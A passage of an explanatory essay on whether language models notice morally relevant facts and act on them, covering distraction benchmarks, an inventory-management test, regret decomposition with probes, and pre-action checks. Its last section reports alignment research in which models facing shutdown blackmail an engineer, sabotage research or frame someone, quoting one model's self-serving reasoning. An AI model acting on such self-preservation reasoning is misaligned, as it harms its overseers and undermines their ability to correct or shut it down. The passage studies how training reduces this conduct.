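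A stable list can still be a bad one, since a model that overlooked the thin children in both versions of Ethan's case would look perfectly stable. The researchers rely on earlier studies to argue that models do well on clean vignettes. Their measure of similarity is also rough. Zhu and Lazar (2026) use a similar one in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and warn that two statements with a high score can still differ in detail. Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved", but accepts that the test may be too easy.

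Other research found that distractions can change a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, drew on experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. They gave models short stories about things like a picnic or a foul smell, followed by an unrelated moral choice. Even when the choice was easy, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim, unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral option by more than 30% on average.

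That was the largest effect, and it came from a small model. GPT-4.1 was steadier, and the stories did not significantly affect its judgments of other people's behaviour. In the moral-choice test, the models could output only a few characters, so they had no room to reason before answering.

MORPH-1K used the same emotional stories, but the two results are compatible because Shaw and colleagues measured which option a model chose, while MORPH-1K measured which features it listed. A model could list the same facts after reading about a foul smell and still weigh them differently.

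### Listing considerations and selecting them

A similar disagreement has arisen over *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists of what good reasoning about each scenario should include. Over a third of the criteria on these checklists concern identifying moral considerations. Models met more than 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those for logical process, which include weighing considerations against one another.

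In one scenario, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but giving them less help could hurt their chances in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the tutor might be hindering their learning, but it concluded that the aim was to improve learning for everyone, ignoring the conflict between the students' learning and their tournament chances.

Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimates the models. The experts were asked to write checklists, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis needn't mention everything on a checklist. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, the results were much better:

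| Model | Share of the experts' checklist covered by the model's analysis | Share covered by the model's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

This is good evidence that the models can produce the considerations experts have in mind, at least for carefully written dilemmas, but weaker evidence that they can select the ones that matter. A long enough list will cover almost any checklist, even if it also includes many irrelevant facts. The small Llama model did about as well as the much larger ones at writing checklists but far worse at writing an analysis, which suggests that listing considerations is the easier task.

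The models' checklists also contained many points the experts left out. Zhu and Lazar regard these as further relevant considerations, but acknowledge that some may not be moral considerations. Many of the added points were about how to reason, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, rather than about the facts of the case.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the instructions for writing them allowed. After two models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the analyses' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but general criteria are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2, so the revised test hardly separates weak models from strong ones.

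### Distracting text in other tasks

Outside ethics, researchers have also tested models on math problems that contain irrelevant information. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that language models were easily distracted. On GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, models also often used numbers that had no bearing on the answer.

Newer models can still be distracted, but the effect depends on the task and on what the extra text looks like. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested models with random documents, unrelated chats and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help with the task. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

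| Task | No extra text | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Using software tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

In mathematics, the extra text made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it had to combine information from several documents, it did well with random text added, but not with text that looked relevant. In the tool-use test, even an unrelated chat nearly halved its score. This is worrying for an assistant that buys tickets, because it uses tools and its context may be full of old conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, though, and newer ones may do better.

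In November 2026, *The Intrusion Pathway* reported that context containing no evidence about the answer still degrades performance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds that overall accuracy hides changes in individual answers that cancel out. For example, if irrelevant text turns ten of a model's correct answers into mistakes and ten of its mistakes into correct answers, its accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed.

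More reasoning doesn't always help models pick out the relevant facts. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models trained to reason about images with the base models they came from. The reasoning models generally mentioned distracting objects more often, especially when they got the answer wrong. They often treated an irrelevant object as evidence and based further reasoning on it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. Its experiments included placing a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before a problem.

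The assistant is therefore more likely to be misled by an old email in which the same client asked to move a different meeting than by the colour of the seats. Vignettes with added details about weather and furniture don't test for this kind of mistake. Lazar suggests using real records of an agent's work in which something morally relevant is known to have happened. People could identify the relevant facts with the help of other software, and researchers could then check whether a model finds them on its own.

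## Whether language-model agents act on what they know

An assistant can find the client's request, explain correctly what it means for the meeting, and still buy the fixed ticket. The knowing-doing gap is an agent's failure to act on a correct belief that it holds or states. It resembles weakness of will in people, but the term doesn't imply that a language model has a will. Two groups of researchers reported the gap in 2024 after watching language models play simple games, and a 2025 study measured it.

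### Right calculations and wrong choices

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In their version, a language model faces a set of coloured buttons and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. A player who keeps pressing the best button so far may never discover a better one. One well-known strategy avoids this by giving each button a score:

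Score = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for buttons that the player has seldom pressed. At each step, the player presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its explanations correctly identified the button with the highest score 87% of the time. But even when the explanation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). When it didn't press the highest-scoring button, it failed to follow its instructions as well as its own calculation.

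Part of the problem was specific to exploration. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard strategy. Rewarding smaller Gemma2 models for good play made them explore more, though still not enough. Results from one fairly weak model in one game show that a model can write down the right answer and then do something else, but not how common this gap is today.

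### Naming a problem and responding to it

Unlike bandit problems, most practical problems have no formula for the right choice. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests four newer models on a longer and messier task. Each model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The importer's costs depend on six things the model can't observe directly: customer demand, a supplier's health, freight prices, congestion at the port, the quality of the goods and the state of a canal. The model gets only indirect evidence of these, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth. Every week it has to decide what to order and write down its reasons, which gives a record of what it believed.

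A high bill doesn't show whether a model misread the situation or responded badly to it. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that sees the same weekly figures as the model. The policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever of a short list of actions costs least on average. For comparison, a simple rule ignores all the symptoms and tops up the stock to the same level every week. A model's skill score is its position between the two:

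Skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. The model saved $562 compared with the simple rule, while the reference policy saved an average of $2,169, so the model's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score below 0 means the model would have done better to ignore the symptoms.

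| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks when stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Grok and DeepSeek were slightly quicker than the other two, but their responses to the problems lost them money.

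#### Reacting too little and too much

In one run, Claude recognised in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped its order by sea. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks but ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. It finished with four weeks in a row without stock, each costing between $660 and $823. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

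DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, but fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered another 80 units. It was selling about 20 units a week and already had 117 on the way. The canal soon reopened, but the costs continued, and DeepSeek's skill for that run was −1.45.

An agent that over-reacts also fails to act on what it knows, because a correct belief supports a response of a particular size. Flying in a unit costs $15, and a missed sale costs $20. If the unit has no later use, flying it in is worthwhile only when the chance of otherwise missing a sale is above three quarters. A model that flies in stock at every sign of trouble will seldom run out, but it may spend more than it saves. Similarly, if a client's requests raise the chance of a move only to 0.3, an assistant that books a flexible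 ticket after each request will lose 3 on average.

A single model can make both kinds of mistake. Claude's skill was negative in nine runs, and in each of them it spent more on air freight alone than it lost relative to the simple rule. Most of those air orders responded to real disruptions, so it was overdoing a sensible response. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never used its option to fix the rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

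How often a model runs out of stock is a poor measure of how often it fails to act on what it knows. In runs that combined long port congestion with rising demand, the four models ran out in 34–43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. But across all runs, every model ran out more often in weeks when it named a problem than in weeks when it missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude), probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from a decision made several weeks earlier, because sea freight takes at least three weeks.

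#### How much of the loss is a knowing-doing gap

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly in acting, not in perceiving. That seems broadly right, but a model can identify a problem without knowing enough to deal with it. The reference policy uses the true odds, such as the 85% chance that congestion at the port will last another week, while the models had only a verbal description. If a model identified the congestion but misjudged how long it would last, its poor order may have been a sensible response to that mistaken belief.

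Claude's stranded shipments are a clearer example. Claude mentioned the long waits at the port and the 104 units in transit in the same explanation, but didn't connect them. Similarly, Lois knew that her fish contained salmonella but didn't see how that affected whether she should eat it.

Each model also had only one run per scenario, and the claim that Grok and DeepSeek overspent on protection comes from reading some of their runs, since nobody has broken down their costs. Still, differences of a few percentage points in noticing problems can't explain the large differences in skill.

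### Separating bad choices from uncertainty

Even an agent that acts perfectly on its beliefs will sometimes do the wrong thing because it is uncertain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, split an agent's expected loss to take account of this. The regret of an action is the value of the best action minus the value of the one the agent took. Suppose the agent gives probability q(s) to each state s, and V(s, a) is the value of action a in that state. If the agent takes action c, then:

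Expected regret = Σ q(s) · [max over a of V(s, a)] − Σ q(s) · V(s, c)

The first sum is what the agent could expect if it learned the true state before acting. The second is what it can expect from c. Now let B be the most it can expect from any single action without learning more:

B = max over a of [Σ q(s) · V(s, a)]

If we subtract B from the first sum and add it back before the second, the regret splits into two parts:

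Expected regret = [B − Σ q(s) · V(s, c)] + [Σ q(s) · max over a of V(s, a) − B]

The first bracket is the belief-action gap, the loss from choosing something other than the best action given one's beliefs. The second is the loss from uncertainty, which equals the value of perfect information. For the ticket case, with a 0.7 chance that the meeting will move, the split looks like this:

| | Fixed ticket | Flexible ticket |
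|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 33 | 0 |
| Loss from uncertainty | 9 | 9 |
| Expected regret | 42 | 9 |

The assistant can avoid the 33 by buying the flexible ticket. It can't avoid the 9 without finding out whether the meeting will move.

#### The grid experiment

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. They compared the move it made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

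The researchers had to estimate the model's beliefs and values. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes predicted where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, the researchers worked backwards from its moves to find which situations it seemed to favour.

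Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total expected regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves fit its beliefs better but made those beliefs less certain.

Before the model reasoned, the probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time in situations the probes had not been trained on. After reasoning, this fell to 60.8%. The model may still have known its position, because the probes read only the last three tokens (short pieces of text) before the move, and the model could still look back at the map.

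The estimated values are also unreliable, so these numbers are rough even though the split itself is exact. In new situations, the values predicted 29% of the model's immediate moves, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions, and 45% of its moves after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have fallen partly because the moves after reasoning were easier to predict.

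### Whether decodable information counts as knowledge

A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about a fact, which is weaker than showing that the model knows the fact. Anyone who can count a tree's rings can tell its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Likewise, a probe may pick up information that the rest of the network never uses.

We could say that an agent knows a fact only if it can use the fact for something, such as answering a question about it. Silva's definition of possessing a reason has a similar requirement. This test is more sensible than requiring the agent to use the fact in every relevant choice. Under that stricter requirement, an agent that failed to use a fact would not know it, so there could be no knowing-doing gap.

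gpt-oss-20b passed this test in three cases where it walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the same map, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They asked in a separate query, however, so the answers show that the model could work out the fact, not that it had done so when it chose its move. Hoek's traveller, who could spell "dreamt" but couldn't solve the sphinx's riddle, was in a similar position.

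The researchers also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and checked which move it favoured. The favoured move changed in 682 cases, but the accuracy of the model's answers about the current state changed in only 14 of them. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of its answers stayed correct. So a wrong belief about the map doesn't seem to explain many of its bad moves.

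Another test is to change the information and see whether the choice changes. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning that endorsed its second-favourite move. This always changed its preference when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. Editing the model's activations was much less effective. A probe could measure from the activations how close the model was to a decision, but pushing them towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push did. Other edits might work better, so this doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the information.

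The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger when a model writes down a fact while choosing, as Gemma2 did with its scores. But such evidence may become harder to get. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models write down less of the information they use, researchers will have to rely more on probes and similar tools, despite their weaknesses.

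### Facts overlooked and facts never gathered

An assistant that buys the wrong ticket may have read the client's emailed request and overlooked it, or it may never have opened the email. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, looked for both failures in 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini from each of two simulated environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as finding and heating an object. AppWorld has nine everyday apps, including email and shopping. For each run, the researchers checked whether the information the model needed was already in its context when it made its mistake.

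| Main cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was in the context, but the agent overlooked it | 20 (66.7%) | 10 (33.3%) |
| The agent never gathered the fact | 8 (26.7%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Something else | 2 (6.7%) | 9 (30.0%) |

In one failure of the second kind, a user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all their apps. The agent deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app had stored it.

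With only 30 runs from each environment, these shares are imprecise. The true share of AppWorld failures that involve overlooked facts could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. A language model classified the AppWorld failures, while a simple text-matching program classified the ALFWorld ones, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often the agent overlooks facts in general. It does suggest that both problems are common enough to need attention, and that gathering more information would fix only one of them.

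#### Checking before acting

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues check each action that would change something, such as placing an order, just before the agent takes it. A second model searches the agent's records for facts that bear on the action, and can look up missing ones. It then approves the action or sends it back with the conflicting evidence. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%, and the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 73.4% to 84.2%.

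The timing of a check and the evidence behind it both seem to matter. On AppWorld's ordinary tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to survey the apps before starting slightly lowered its success rate, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the survey came too early, before the agent knew what it would do, so the useful facts got buried in its records. Asking the agent to criticise its own proposed actions without looking anything up also made it perform worse. It often rejected good actions because of false assumptions about the apps.

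These results support having the ticket assistant check for overlooked facts just before it pays. Each check uses extra computation, which is easier to justify for a purchase than for a search.

#### Acting to get better evidence

Sometimes an agent needs to do something before the evidence can help it. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, compare this to turning a Rubik's Cube to see its far side. Turning the whole cube doesn't bring the puzzle any closer to a solution, but it helps with choosing the next move. Psychologists call this an epistemic action, and Liu and colleagues describe three kinds that software agents could use:

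- **Acquiring** evidence the agent doesn't have. The assistant could ask the client whether the meeting is likely to move.
- **Transforming** evidence into a more useful form. It could put the fares and the possible dates into a table.
- **Probing** something to produce new evidence. It could start to change a similar ticket on the railway's website and see what fee appears before confirming.

An agent can use the value of information to choose among these actions only if its designers have made them available. An assistant with no way to contact the client can't ask about the meeting, even if it accurately estimates how useful an answer would be.

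Liu and colleagues propose testing whether agents recognise when they need better evidence. Researchers would tell the agent which epistemic action to take in one condition, and leave it to think of the same action in the other. Much better performance when told would mean that the agent could carry out the action but didn't realise it was needed. They haven't run this test, and their paper contains no experiments. The test would be a useful addition to ACCORD, where a second model prompts the check, so the agent doesn't have to see the need for one.

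### Training models on reasons

A model can also notice the relevant facts, act as its stated reasoning recommends, and still behave badly because of what it values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model about to be shut down has found out that the engineer responsible is having an affair. In a response they quote, the model acknowledged that using this "could be considered blackmail" but decided that its main goal was more important. The fault was in how it ranked its reasons, and more facts about the situation would not have corrected that.

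The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
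| Nearly three times as much of this reasoned data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because learning to give good advice affected what the model did in a very different setting. In the training conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them, whereas in the test the AI has to act using software tools. Yet this training worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better overall in a broader audit of its behaviour.

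Training on cases that resemble the test was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training relied on the broader methods. These included training on stories about AIs acting well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. In a separate experiment, such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, without any examples of the test.

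#### Whether the reasons make the difference

The reasons may not have caused the improvement. Many of the plain examples ignored the opportunity to do wrong, while the reasoned ones discussed it, so the reasoned examples may have taught the model to notice an ethical question rather than to understand why one answer is better. The advice data was also carefully rewritten to match the constitution. Without that last step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered too.

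Another experiment better isolates the effect of reasons. According to Anthropic, examples of good behaviour leave open which principle a model should learn from them, and training the model first on documents that explain the principles can reduce this ambiguity. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a test of this by Chloe Li and colleagues with two identical models. One was first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. Both then learned the preferences from the same examples. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the examples were the same, the explanations must have caused the difference.

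Li and colleagues also used the method on dilemmas in which an AI learns that it will be shut down. Misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one open model and from 68% to 5% in another. They haven't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which could push a model towards whatever earns the most reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through some reinforcement learning, but the training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

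These results are encouraging for a few kinds of dilemma, but they don't show that training on reasons works in general. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their study, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can work on one unfamiliar test and fail on many others. But Lindsey's draws on more experience with newer models, and it is a good reason not to assume that a lesson will generalize. An assistant that has learned why an employer restricts train tickets might or might not apply the same reasoning to hotels and taxis, so its developers would have to test each.
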